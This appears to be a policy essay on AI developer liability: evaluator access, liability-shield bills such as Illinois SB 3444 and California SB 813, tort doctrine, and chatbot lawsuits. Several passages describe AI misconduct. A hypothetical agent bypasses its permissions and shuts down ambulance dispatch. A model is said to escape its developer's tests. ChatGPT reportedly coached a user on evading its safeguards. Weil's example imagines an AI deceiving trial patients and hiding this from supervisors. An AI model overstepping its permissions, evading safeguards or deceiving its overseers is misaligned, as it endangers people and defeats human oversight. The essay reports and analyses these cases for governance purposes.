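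Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. The two companies were already business partners and share a business group under a deal announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. Anthropic says it has not settled the standards for funding, access and reporting, and it is discussing trials with nonprofits that would fund their own work.

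Anthropic's choice of Accenture as an evaluator may conflict with the rules Anthropic proposed in June for a law. According to the California Assembly committee, these rules would require an evaluator to have no financial interest in the developer, and individual reviewers to have no major conflicts of interest. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic makes it doubtful that the company meets the first condition, though the staff of Faculty, the Accenture AI business leading the work, might meet the second. The proposal would also give evaluators the unredacted risk report and leave them largely free to publish their criticisms, apart from confidential details.

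OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The agreements give them less access than an employee has. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the evaluators' teams and choose which of its staff they may interview. Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

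In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the evaluators are credible and their work is valuable, especially since nobody forced OpenAI to allow it. But he thinks the agreements do not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning the pledge, and he reads this as a retreat from the stronger promise.

Apollo negotiated the most detailed known protections for its independence. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports on whether the company's models could secretly work against its intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

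Anything Apollo learns from talking to employees is harder to publish. Apollo must either establish the point independently or get OpenAI to confirm it formally. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined, but not what the employee said.

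## Should compliance shield a developer from lawsuits?

California's new audit scheme is voluntary, so developers need a reason to join. A legislature can give them one by offering protection from lawsuits to those that meet certain conditions. Under the three state laws on frontier AI, a developer that keeps every promise in its safety programme can still be sued for the harm it causes. A 2026 bill in Illinois would have removed that risk for the largest disasters while requiring very little of developers in return.

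The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, would have shielded developers from liability for "critical harms" unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly. State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill in February. To qualify for the shield, a developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a transparency report at release. A critical harm meant at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It also had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

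### A negligent developer under SB 3444

Suppose the developer in the Sacramento example also sells its agent to hospitals across Illinois. One night the agent bypasses its permissions and shuts down ambulance dispatch software around the state, and 120 patients die. The developer had never tested for this behaviour, although its competitors routinely did. A jury could easily find that negligent. Under SB 3444, a court would have had to consider five points:

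1. **The harm.** More than 100 people died and the agent acted alone. A person who broke into the dispatch system and shut it down would have committed a crime, so this is probably a critical harm.
2. **The developer's state of mind.** Recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk. This developer never thought of the risk, so it was careless but not reckless.
3. **The protocol.** The bill required high-level summaries on seven topics, including testing, risk thresholds and cybersecurity, but set no minimum standard for any of them. The developer had to state "whether and how" it would use outside assessors, so it could answer that it would not.
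4. **Following the protocol.** The developer had promised to test for other dangers, and it did.
5. **The transparency report.** The developer named the model and summarised its test results and its response to the risks it found.

The families would have recovered nothing from the developer. If the agent had killed 60 people, the shield would not have applied and the developer could have owed full damages. A developer near the threshold would have had a reason to prove that more people were hurt. Unlike SB 53, the bill did not require the casualties to come from a single incident, so the developer could have tried to add several accidents together.

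The recklessness test also favoured developers that did not look for problems. If an engineer had warned managers that the agent might bypass its permissions, the families could have argued that the company knew of the danger and ignored it. The bill limited this problem by requiring the protocol to cover testing for reasonably foreseeable critical harms, but the developer chose the tests.

A developer could also have qualified without meeting all these conditions. It did not have to publish anything new if it reasonably foresaw no material difference between the model and one it had already evaluated similarly. If it had produced a similar protocol, it could instead agree to be bound by the European Union's code of practice, or sign an agreement letting a federal agency evaluate its models, though the models did not have to pass.

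Under the Illinois bill, a developer could also comply by following another state's "substantially similar" framework. It could therefore have argued that following California's SB 53 protected it from lawsuits in Illinois, even though SB 53 expressly preserves victims' existing rights.

### OpenAI's support and retreat

Tolomia (2026) reported in April that OpenAI supported the bill (*OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). Anthropic opposed it, and its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). That overstates the bill's reach, because developers could still be sued for smaller harms and for reckless conduct.

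Two law professors criticised the bill's standard of fault. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities does not usually depend on a company's state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove in an AI case. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because it gave near-total protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for a very weak requirement.

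In May OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety and a path towards national standards, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence on the safe harbour for approval.

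That explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text, which made publishing a protocol and report a condition of the shield but did not require any developer to publish them. The sponsor had also described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI", according to Transformer. Still, OpenAI's change of position was substantive, because it also endorsed SB 315, the bill with mandatory audits that Illinois enacted in July.

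SB 3444 made little progress. Its official record lists no committee vote (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May, and in July BillTrack50 (2026) showed no further action.

### Protection in exchange for certification

Two earlier proposals set conditions for developers that went beyond publication. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that a government commission license private bodies to write safety standards and certify the developers that met them. A developer could choose whether to join and which body to use, and would be audited once a year. In return, it would be protected from tort suits over customers' misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

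Ball's shield would protect a developer when a fraudster uses its model to write convincing emails, but not when the model escapes from the developer's own tests. Ball gives almost exactly the second example and writes that OpenAI could and probably should face liability for it. His shield would therefore not have protected OpenAI from lawsuits over the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. It also should not cover the Sacramento deaths, unless the developer could show that the hospital had misused the agent.

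Ball defends the protection by comparing AI to electricity and telephones. A fraud victim cannot sue the phone company that carried the call, and holding such companies liable for every misuse would make them responsible for much of what people do. He also argues that negligence law depends on which harms a company could reasonably foresee, and that almost any harm is foreseeable from a technology as general as intelligence.

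The comparison with electricity is strongest for misuse that no developer could reasonably detect. An electricity company cannot tell whether a customer is using its current to commit fraud, but an AI developer can sometimes recognise a harmful request and refuse it. Ball himself lists monitoring for illicit requests among the precautions that only a developer could take primary responsibility for. A negligence rule would make the developer pay only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. Ball replies that judges and juries without technical expertise would decide what care was reasonable, and that one bad ruling could set the American industry back in its race with China.

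The original version of California's SB 813, from March 2025, was broader. The attorney general would have designated private certifiers called multistakeholder regulatory organisations. If one of them had certified a model by the time it injured somebody, the developer would have had an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even if the plaintiff proves every element of it. The only exception was for intentional misconduct, so the defence could have protected even a reckless developer. It also covered personal injury and property damage of any size, including the three deaths in Sacramento.

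In a staff analysis that April, the California Senate Judiciary Committee identified several weaknesses in the bill. The attorney general had to assess whether a certifier was independent of the AI industry, but the draft gave no test for this and left certifiers to audit their own independence. The attorney general also could not amend a certifier's plan. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, thought only a handful of bodies would qualify, including itself. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his proposal, though he said the views in it were his own.

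The attorney general could have revoked a certifier's designation after one of its certified models caused significant harm. But the defence depended on the model's status at the time of the injury, so revocation would not have helped people already hurt. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, both opposed the draft.

Legislators first weakened the defence and then dropped it. Digests of the successive drafts on CalMatters' bill tracker describe an intermediate version in which certification created a presumption of reasonable care, which a plaintiff could have rebutted with evidence that the developer had been careless. Under the enacted text on GovBuddy, an audit counts only as evidence.

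| | Harms covered | Who writes the safety standard | Effect on a lawsuit | What removes the protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 | At least 100 casualties or $1 billion in property damage | The developer | No liability | Intent or recklessness |
| Ball's proposal | Misuse by customers | A licensed private body | No tort liability | Recklessness, deceit or gross negligence; loss of certification |
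| SB 813, March 2025 | Any personal injury or property damage | A designated private body | Complete defence | Intentional misconduct |
| SB 813 as enacted | Any harm from an AI system | A state agency identifies standards | An audit counts as evidence | There is no shield to lose |

Ball also suggests a version limited to smaller harms, such as incidents with less than $500 million in property damage. Above that level, the developer would have only a presumption of reasonable care, or no protection. SB 3444 instead offered protection only when the damage was enormous.

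### The case for a shield

The best argument for a shield is that it lets a developer know in advance what it has to do. Without one, the developer chooses its precautions now and learns years later whether a jury considers them adequate. That uncertainty can discourage even a careful company from releasing a useful product. Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* made this case for the 2025 draft, presenting certification as a way to provide predictability and reward early action.

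A shield also gives developers a reason to accept outside scrutiny that the state does not require. The law firm Pillsbury advised companies to include the proposed certification in their legal defence, risk management and insurance planning, which suggests the incentive would have mattered. Under the enacted SB 813, a developer that hires an auditor gets only a piece of evidence for court. The software industry group BSA objected even to that, fearing that giving undefined standards weight in court would turn voluntary audits into an expectation.

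Protection from lawsuits could also make developers more candid, as immunity seems to have done for facilities under the EPA's self-disclosure policy. But a shield encourages candour only if developers must be candid to receive it. The March 2025 draft of SB 813 came close to requiring this, because certifiers had to plan how developers would disclose risks and incidents to them. SB 3444 required no incident reports, and to qualify for its shield, a developer had to follow its own protocol only until the model was released.

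These benefits depend on whether the standard requires enough care. In an earlier example, a $30 million safeguard cut the chance of a $2 billion accident from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. Under a negligence rule, a developer that could pay in full but skipped the safeguard would face $60 million in expected damages, leaving aside disputes over causation. A complete shield would reduce that to zero. A presumption that defeated half of the victims' valid claims would reduce it to $30 million, the cost of the safeguard. The developer would not gain financially from buying the safeguard in either case, unless the standard required it.

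Under SB 3444, the developer would have written that standard, and existing safety programmes contain vague thresholds and goals that a company can meet without reducing risk. Private certifiers would be an improvement, but developers would choose among them, as factories in Gujarat chose their auditors. Ball recognises the danger of a race to the bottom and proposes letting the government revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would remove the protection from every developer it had certified. That would give developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers, but it could also make the government reluctant to revoke a licence, because careful developers would lose their protection along with careless ones.

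A shield from lawsuits makes more sense if a well-informed public body sets the standard, checks compliance, and can withdraw the protection from a developer that hides information. Schwartzstein and Shleifer's theory also assumes a well-informed regulator, which SB 3444 lacked.

### What compliance normally proves

American courts generally treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence of reasonable care, not as a complete defence. A driver who keeps to the speed limit on an icy road can still be negligent, because the limit sets a minimum standard of care and does not account for every danger. Likewise, a jury may take into account that a product met the government's safety standard and still find its design defective.

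Breaking a safety rule usually hurts a company in court more than following it helps. In many states, a court will treat the breach of a statute meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred as negligence in itself, unless the defendant has an excuse. This is reasonable if the rules are minimum standards, since breaking one shows a lack of basic care, and a company can follow them all without doing everything it should have.

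A company's own safety programme deserves less weight than a government standard because no public authority has judged it adequate. It is closer to an industry custom, which courts do not treat as conclusive either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios for weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may have been too slow to adopt a precaution.

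SB 813, as enacted, follows the ordinary rule. If the Sacramento developer had passed an audit, it could show the jury the result, and the families could argue that the auditor never looked at the agent's permissions.

### When federal approval blocks a lawsuit

The best-known exceptions are for medical products. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court considered a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's artery. The FDA had put the device through premarket approval, its most demanding review, which took about 1,200 hours per application on average. The maker needed permission for any design change that affected safety. Congress had barred states from imposing different or additional safety "requirements" on such devices, and the Court held that "requirements" included the duties enforced in ordinary negligence and strict liability suits.

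Despite this protection, patients could sue under state law if the maker had broken a duty that matched the FDA's own requirements. In 1996, in *Medtronic v. Lohr*, the Court had also allowed suits over a device that reached the market through a much shorter review, averaging about 20 hours. Reviewers mainly checked whether the device was equivalent to an older one, not whether it was safe. The broader protection therefore applied to devices the government had examined much more closely. SB 3444 would have protected developers without any government review of their models.

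Even a thorough review can miss dangers that appear later. The FDA then relies heavily on manufacturers to report injuries, and many of those reports arrive late. A patient barred from suing depends on the agency learning of the problem some other way.

The Court reached a different result for a drug in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine, a musician in Vermont, lost her forearm after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug in a way that let it reach an artery. Wyeth argued that a state jury could not find the warning inadequate because the FDA had approved the label. The Court disagreed, because Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA's permission. It added that manufacturers knew more about their drugs than the agency did, and that lawsuits could uncover hazards and encourage companies to disclose them.

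An AI developer today is more like Wyeth than Medtronic because it knows more about its models than any regulator and usually needs nobody's permission to add a safeguard. The freedom to act also decided *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), in which the Court blocked similar claims against makers of generic drugs because federal law required them to copy the brand-name label. A developer would have a stronger claim to protection if a regulator had approved its safeguards in detail and forbidden it to change them.

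In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients injured by bone screws in their spines claimed that a consultant had misled the FDA about the screws' intended use to get them onto the market. The Supreme Court held that the patients could not sue under state law for fraud on the agency, because policing such fraud was the FDA's job. The Court feared that such suits would lead companies to send the FDA large amounts of information it did not want.

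If Congress created a federal certificate for AI models, developers could use *Buckman* to resist claims that they had obtained a certificate by deceit. Victims would then depend on the agency that issued it to discover the deception, which is hard when the developer holds most of the evidence. Congress could avoid this by expressly allowing victims to challenge a certificate obtained through false or incomplete information.

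### Michigan's experiment with immunity

A 1995 Michigan law gave drug makers a compliance shield. They were generally immune from product liability suits in the state if the FDA had approved the drug and its label and the company had complied with that approval. The law made exceptions for companies that had bribed officials, or had withheld or misrepresented information that would have led the FDA to refuse or withdraw its approval.

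*Buckman* undermined the exception for false information. In 2004 a federal appeals court covering Michigan held that patients could not use it unless the federal government itself had found that the company committed fraud. In 2006 a different appeals court disagreed, in a case brought by Michigan patients over the diabetes drug Rezulin. The Supreme Court split four to four on that case in 2008, so a patient's chance of getting past the shield could still depend on which court heard the claim.

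Legislators wrote the immunity with private lawsuits in mind, but it also blocked a suit by the state. In 2011 a Michigan appeals court held that it barred the attorney general's attempt to recover public money spent on Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck had withdrawn because of heart risks. SB 3444 could have had a similar effect, because its wording did not limit the protection to suits by private victims.

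Michigan's legislature repealed the drug immunity in 2023, effective February 2024. The law's history shows that an exception for dishonest companies may fail if victims cannot prove the dishonesty themselves. It doesn't show whether the law made drugs more dangerous, since manufacturers sold the same products in states where patients could sue.

### What the federal bills would displace

Congress could settle the question for every state. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, would displace state rules on frontier developers' transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors said these include laws in California, New York and Illinois. The bill would leave general state law in place, which should include ordinary negligence and product liability, so the Sacramento families could probably still sue.

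In exchange, the FRONTIER Act would create federal duties that are stronger in some respects. A developer would have 72 hours to report a loss of control over a model, even if nobody was hurt. That would close the gap in SB 53 that the Hugging Face attack exposed. However, the bill has no clause ending the preemption if a court strikes down the federal duties, so states could lose their reporting rules without a federal replacement.

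The Great American AI Act, an earlier discussion draft from Congress, had a broader bar on state regulation of AI development but left states free to regulate how people used AI. Whether such a bar blocked lawsuits would depend on its wording. A ban on state "requirements" blocked tort claims in *Riegel*, but a ban on any state "law or regulation" on boat safety did not block them in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002).

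The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from civil suits over errors made by AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish documents describing the model and its intended behaviour. It would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct. Unlike SB 3444, the bill would cover everyday mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis, and leave a trained professional responsible for checking the tool's work. The bill probably would not cover an agent running a hospital's servers by itself.

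Even a federal law that preserves lawsuits can block some of them. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that a 1987 car should have had a driver's airbag, because the federal regulator had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several safety devices. The statute stated that compliance with a federal standard did not exempt anyone from common-law liability, but the Court held that this did not protect lawsuits that conflicted with the regulator's aims. An AI developer could make the same argument if a federal auditor had let it choose among several safeguards. To prevent that, Congress would need to make clear that the federal standard is a minimum and that a jury may expect more.

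## What can liability add, and where does it fail?

Even if no shield blocks a victim's claim, the victim still has to prove it. In an ordinary negligence case, that means showing that the developer owed the victim a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. Existing law already exposes frontier developers to such claims, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), but courts have decided so few cases about general-purpose models that it is uncertain how they would rule on any of these points.

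### Duty, breach, causation and damage

Duty is the easiest step to establish when the developer's own system does the harm, because everyone owes reasonable care to the people they foreseeably put at risk. Duty is harder to establish when a criminal uses the system. Courts usually excuse a defendant that could not have foreseen a third party's misuse. A frontier developer would struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen many crimes, because its own published safety programme lists them as risks. But judges have some freedom to decide what was foreseeable, and some have protected gun makers from suits over misuse that was plainly foreseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect that states could differ over AI as they have over guns.

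Breach is hard to prove because nobody has settled what reasonable care requires of an AI developer. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary standards, such as the US government's framework for managing AI risks, can already fill part of this gap, because courts consult them when deciding what was reasonable.

Plaintiffs can lose when there is no clear standard for judging a company's conduct, as a defamation case against OpenAI shows. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued the company after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused him of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable company in its position would have done differently.

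Causation is probably the hardest step. The victim has to show that the harm would not have happened if the developer had taken proper care, and even the developer may not know why a model behaved as it did. Someone who loses a bank password to a thief may never learn that AI was involved. Several companies may also share the blame, as in the Sacramento example.

Unlike most accidents, an AI failure can sometimes be rerun to test whether a missing safeguard would have prevented it. If the developer has kept the model and the logs, an expert can give the model the same inputs with and without the safeguard and compare the results. The results may vary from run to run, so the test would yield only a probability, but a civil plaintiff generally has to show only that the safeguard would more likely than not have prevented the harm.

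Courts award damages for death, injury and harm to property far more readily than for election interference, which harms everyone a little, and they award none for a near miss.

Some plaintiffs try to avoid arguing about reasonable care by claiming that the model is a defective product, though many states' rules on defective design resemble negligence. The claim works only if a court accepts that a model is a product. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found that courts most often said software was not a product unless it came inside a physical object.

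### The lawsuits so far

Plaintiffs are now testing these steps, mostly in cases about chatbot conversations rather than the catastrophes that the state laws address. By late November 2026, none of the main injury suits had produced a reported ruling on whether the developer was liable.

| Case | What the plaintiffs allege | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, California state court | ChatGPT fed users' delusions or encouraged suicide | Court coordinated 12 suits in February; more have followed |
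| Soelberg estate, federal court in California | ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who killed his mother and himself | Judge let it continue alongside a state suit over the mother's death |
| Tumbler Ridge, federal court in California | OpenAI should have warned police about a user who later killed eight people | 41 suits; OpenAI asked for dismissal on 18 November |
| Florida State University, federal court in Florida | ChatGPT helped a gunman or failed to recognise the threat | OpenAI has asked for dismissal of the amended suits |
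| *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, federal court in Florida | A chatbot's design contributed to a teenager's suicide | Survived a motion to dismiss in May 2025, then settled |

The Tumbler Ridge suits depend on whether OpenAI had a legal duty to act. OpenAI closed the shooter's first account in June 2025, after its safety system flagged conversations about gun violence, but did not tell the police. The plaintiffs say that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió un a juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). OpenAI, which wrote its own threshold for referrals, replies that it concluded the case did not meet it. SB 53 would not have required a report even if it had been in force, because the conversations fit none of its four categories of incident.

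One plaintiff relies on a California rule that psychotherapists must act to protect people their patients threaten. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*, reports that OpenAI rejects the comparison. Its argument is reasonable, because the rule grew out of the relationship between a professional and a patient, and OpenAI says that none of the shooter's messages mentioned the school. The plaintiffs' stronger point is their claim that the company's own reviewers saw the danger and said so.

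OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment protects chatbot conversations and that ChatGPT is an online service, not a product. Field's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026) reports that the company makes the second argument in the Florida State University cases too. Lawyers disagree about whether *Garcia* decided that a chatbot is a product. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says the court found that it was, whereas Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the court left the question open. The judge treated the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. She was deciding only whether the case could proceed, so *Garcia* is not a ruling on the merits.

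Plaintiffs suing social media companies have won by drawing the same distinction between design and content. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a jury's award of millions of dollars against Meta and YouTube, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed a child regardless of the content on it, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Meta expects an appeals court to overturn the ruling. The distinction may be harder to draw for a chatbot, because its design determines what it writes.

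The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, are suing OpenAI, which disputes that ChatGPT caused his death. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI blames his misuse of ChatGPT and says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken during long conversations, which will help his parents argue that the company knew of the problem.

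Rulings may come slowly because most viable claims settle first. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that David Eby, then premier of British Columbia, blamed 30 of the Tumbler Ridge suits on OpenAI's decision to leave mediation. Successful mediation would have paid families sooner, but it would not have clarified when other developers must call the police.

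### What the suits have disclosed

The Tumbler Ridge litigation has brought the shooter's chat history before a court, but the public still cannot read all of it. OpenAI wants the full history to stay sealed, arguing that disclosure could affect the Canadian police investigation. The province and the school district object that this would hide more than 4,000 pages containing over 29,000 messages, and propose blacking out only the sensitive parts. Until the judge decides, outsiders cannot check OpenAI's claim that no message mentioned the school. Journalists at Mother Jones have already published some of the conversations. In one, ChatGPT advised the shooter on how to avoid its safeguards, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026).

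A regulator has had more trouble getting information from OpenAI. In February, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked the company for information about its policies and the shooter's use of ChatGPT. OpenAI did not comply, so the commissioner opened an investigation in June and issued an order in September. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI is now challenging the order in court. This suggests that a regulator's formal powers may be slow to produce evidence when a company resists, but it does not prove that plaintiffs are better investigators than regulators, because the two requests differ in scope.

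In a copyright case, a federal judge ordered OpenAI in January 2026 to give plaintiffs a sample of 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, according to Edelson (2026), a law firm that sues AI companies. No incident-reporting law gives a state comparable access. However, the plaintiffs wanted the sample to look for copied text, and they have no general duty to report other dangers they find in it.

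### Do lawsuits make companies more careful?

Medical malpractice provides the largest body of evidence on deterrence, and most of it is discouraging. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies of whether doctors and hospitals provide better care when they are more likely to be sued.

| Outcome | Studies | Found no link with liability risk | Found some evidence of a link |
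|---|---|---|---|
| Birth injuries and other results of obstetric care | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths among other patients | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable hospital stays | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures of safety and quality | 12 | 7 | 5 |

The review concluded that greater liability, at least in its present form, was not associated with better care. Most of the studies compared places or periods with somewhat more or less liability, so they cannot show what would happen if nobody could sue. Doctors are also unusually well protected from the cost of a lawsuit, because insurers usually pay the damages and often charge similar premiums to careful and careless doctors in the same speciality. An older study of New York hospitals found that fewer than 2 per cent of patients injured by negligence filed a claim.

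Some research does find that liability deters harm. In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black studied five American states that capped malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005. Preventable harm in hospitals gradually rose in those states relative to others. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) estimated that "no-fault" laws, which limit drivers' liability for accidents, increased traffic deaths by about 6 per cent.

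In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell questioned whether product liability is worth its cost. They argued that makers of widely sold products already have strong reasons to be careful, because customers avoid products with a bad reputation and regulators set safety rules. Studies of cars, small aircraft and a childhood vaccine had not shown that lawsuits made these products safer. Victims often had their own insurance, and each dollar of compensation cost roughly another dollar in legal and administrative expenses to deliver.

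John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that a few studies could not support such a sweeping conclusion. They also objected that tort law does more than deter and compensate, because it gives injured people a way to hold the company that wronged them to account. Polinsky and Shavell answered that scepticism was still justified, given how much the system costs and how little evidence there is of its benefits.

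ChatGPT is widely sold, but the other conditions in Polinsky and Shavell's argument fit AI badly. Regulators set detailed safety standards for cars and vaccines, whereas frontier developers in the United States mostly write their own. Customers can abandon a chatbot that harms its users, but people did not have to be customers to be killed at Tumbler Ridge. Lawsuits, rather than the market, helped expose the hazards at GM and DuPont.

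There is a little evidence that lawsuits lead AI companies to change their products. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. Character Technologies stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s that November, while it was defending *Garcia*. Both companies also faced bad publicity and questions from regulators at the time, so the lawsuits may not have been the main reason.

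### Weil's plan for catastrophes

Even a well-run tort system cannot make a company pay more than it has. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that tort law should support regulation but could not replace it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, disagrees. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he proposes strict liability for developers, compulsory insurance, and a new use of punitive damages, which courts normally add to compensation to punish malicious or reckless conduct.

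Weil proposes that when an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a disaster, the court should make the developer pay for the risk of that disaster too. He imagines a system that recruits patients for a drug trial by deceiving and coercing them, and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 people, who each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which is divided among the plaintiffs, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

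The example leaves out how likely such a case was to reach court in the first place. Let P be the chance of the catastrophe, H its cost, q the chance that a smaller accident leads to a successful suit, and D the punitive damages in that suit. The developer expects to pay q × D, which equals the expected cost of the catastrophe only if

D = (P × H) / q.

An award of $2 billion is therefore large enough only if a successful suit was almost certain when the developer deployed the system. If the chance was one in ten, the developer would have expected to pay $200 million, and the right award would be $20 billion. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil says he wants developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause, so the award should increase as warnings become rarer. A large enough award would bankrupt the developer, and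 the judgment-proof problem would return. Weil accepts that his scheme works poorly if small accidents are unlikely to precede large ones.

Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. For example, a developer could train its agents not to lie to patients while leaving in place whatever made them deceptive. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes this could be a problem. He would base punitive damages largely on how closely each kind of accident is tied to catastrophic risk, so that companies would gain most from precautions that reduce both. A court would then have to estimate that connection as well as the risk itself.

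Weil admits that estimating the risk would be hard. If the jury in his example put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent instead of 0.2, the punitive damages would fall by $1 billion. He replies that regulators also have to estimate risks, at least implicitly, and before they have seen a system fail. Regulation therefore doesn't avoid the problem, but a jury that overestimates a risk might bankrupt a company, while a regulator that does so might require an unnecessary test.

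American law presents further obstacles. It generally requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and the accidents Weil has in mind will often involve neither. He says state courts or legislatures could drop that requirement, but they could not change the constitutional limits on punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable, and Weil's example has a ratio of 200 to 1. *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) also bars juries from punishing a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit. Weil can point to *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Court upheld an award 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage than it did.

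Most of the money would also be a windfall for people whose own losses were small. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) suggests sending part of it to an AI safety fund. A civil penalty based on the risk would not require an injury, so after the attack on Hugging Face it would have been easier to impose than the damages Weil proposes.

Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that strict liability could discourage useful innovation, since a developer would pay for all the harm its model causes but receive only part of the benefit. Weil would subsidize the benefits and still charge developers for the risks. He adds that strict liability gives developers a reason to invent new safety methods, whereas negligence law requires only established ones.

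They also object that companies that underestimate their own risks will underestimate their future damages, so liability may deter these companies least. Weil's answer is to involve an insurer, which has less reason to be optimistic.

Weil also accepts that lawsuits cannot address some harms. If Meta released a model openly and Chinese developers learned from it, OpenAI might feel pressure to move faster and then cause an accident, but no court would hold Meta responsible. Liability also wouldn't help much against foreign developers whose courts ignore American judgments, and it wouldn't give a company the means to keep out a hostile state's hackers. For such cases Weil supports some direct regulation and government help with security, so his disagreement with van der Merwe and colleagues is less about which instruments to use than about which to rely on most.

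### Could insurance cover what developers cannot?

Weil would require developers to carry more insurance as their models became more dangerous. A company that could not buy a policy or raise enough capital to insure itself could not deploy the model. Insurers would in effect decide who could release a dangerous model, and developers would start paying for the risk before anyone was hurt.

Liability insurance would improve safety only if insurers could check a developer's precautions, as in Shavell's model. Cohen and Dehejia found that traffic deaths rose when more drivers had insurance, which suggests that insurance made some drivers less careful. Insurers would need to price the risk of a frontier model without reliable tests, which regulators also lack. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that some scholars think people overstate how closely insurers monitor their customers.

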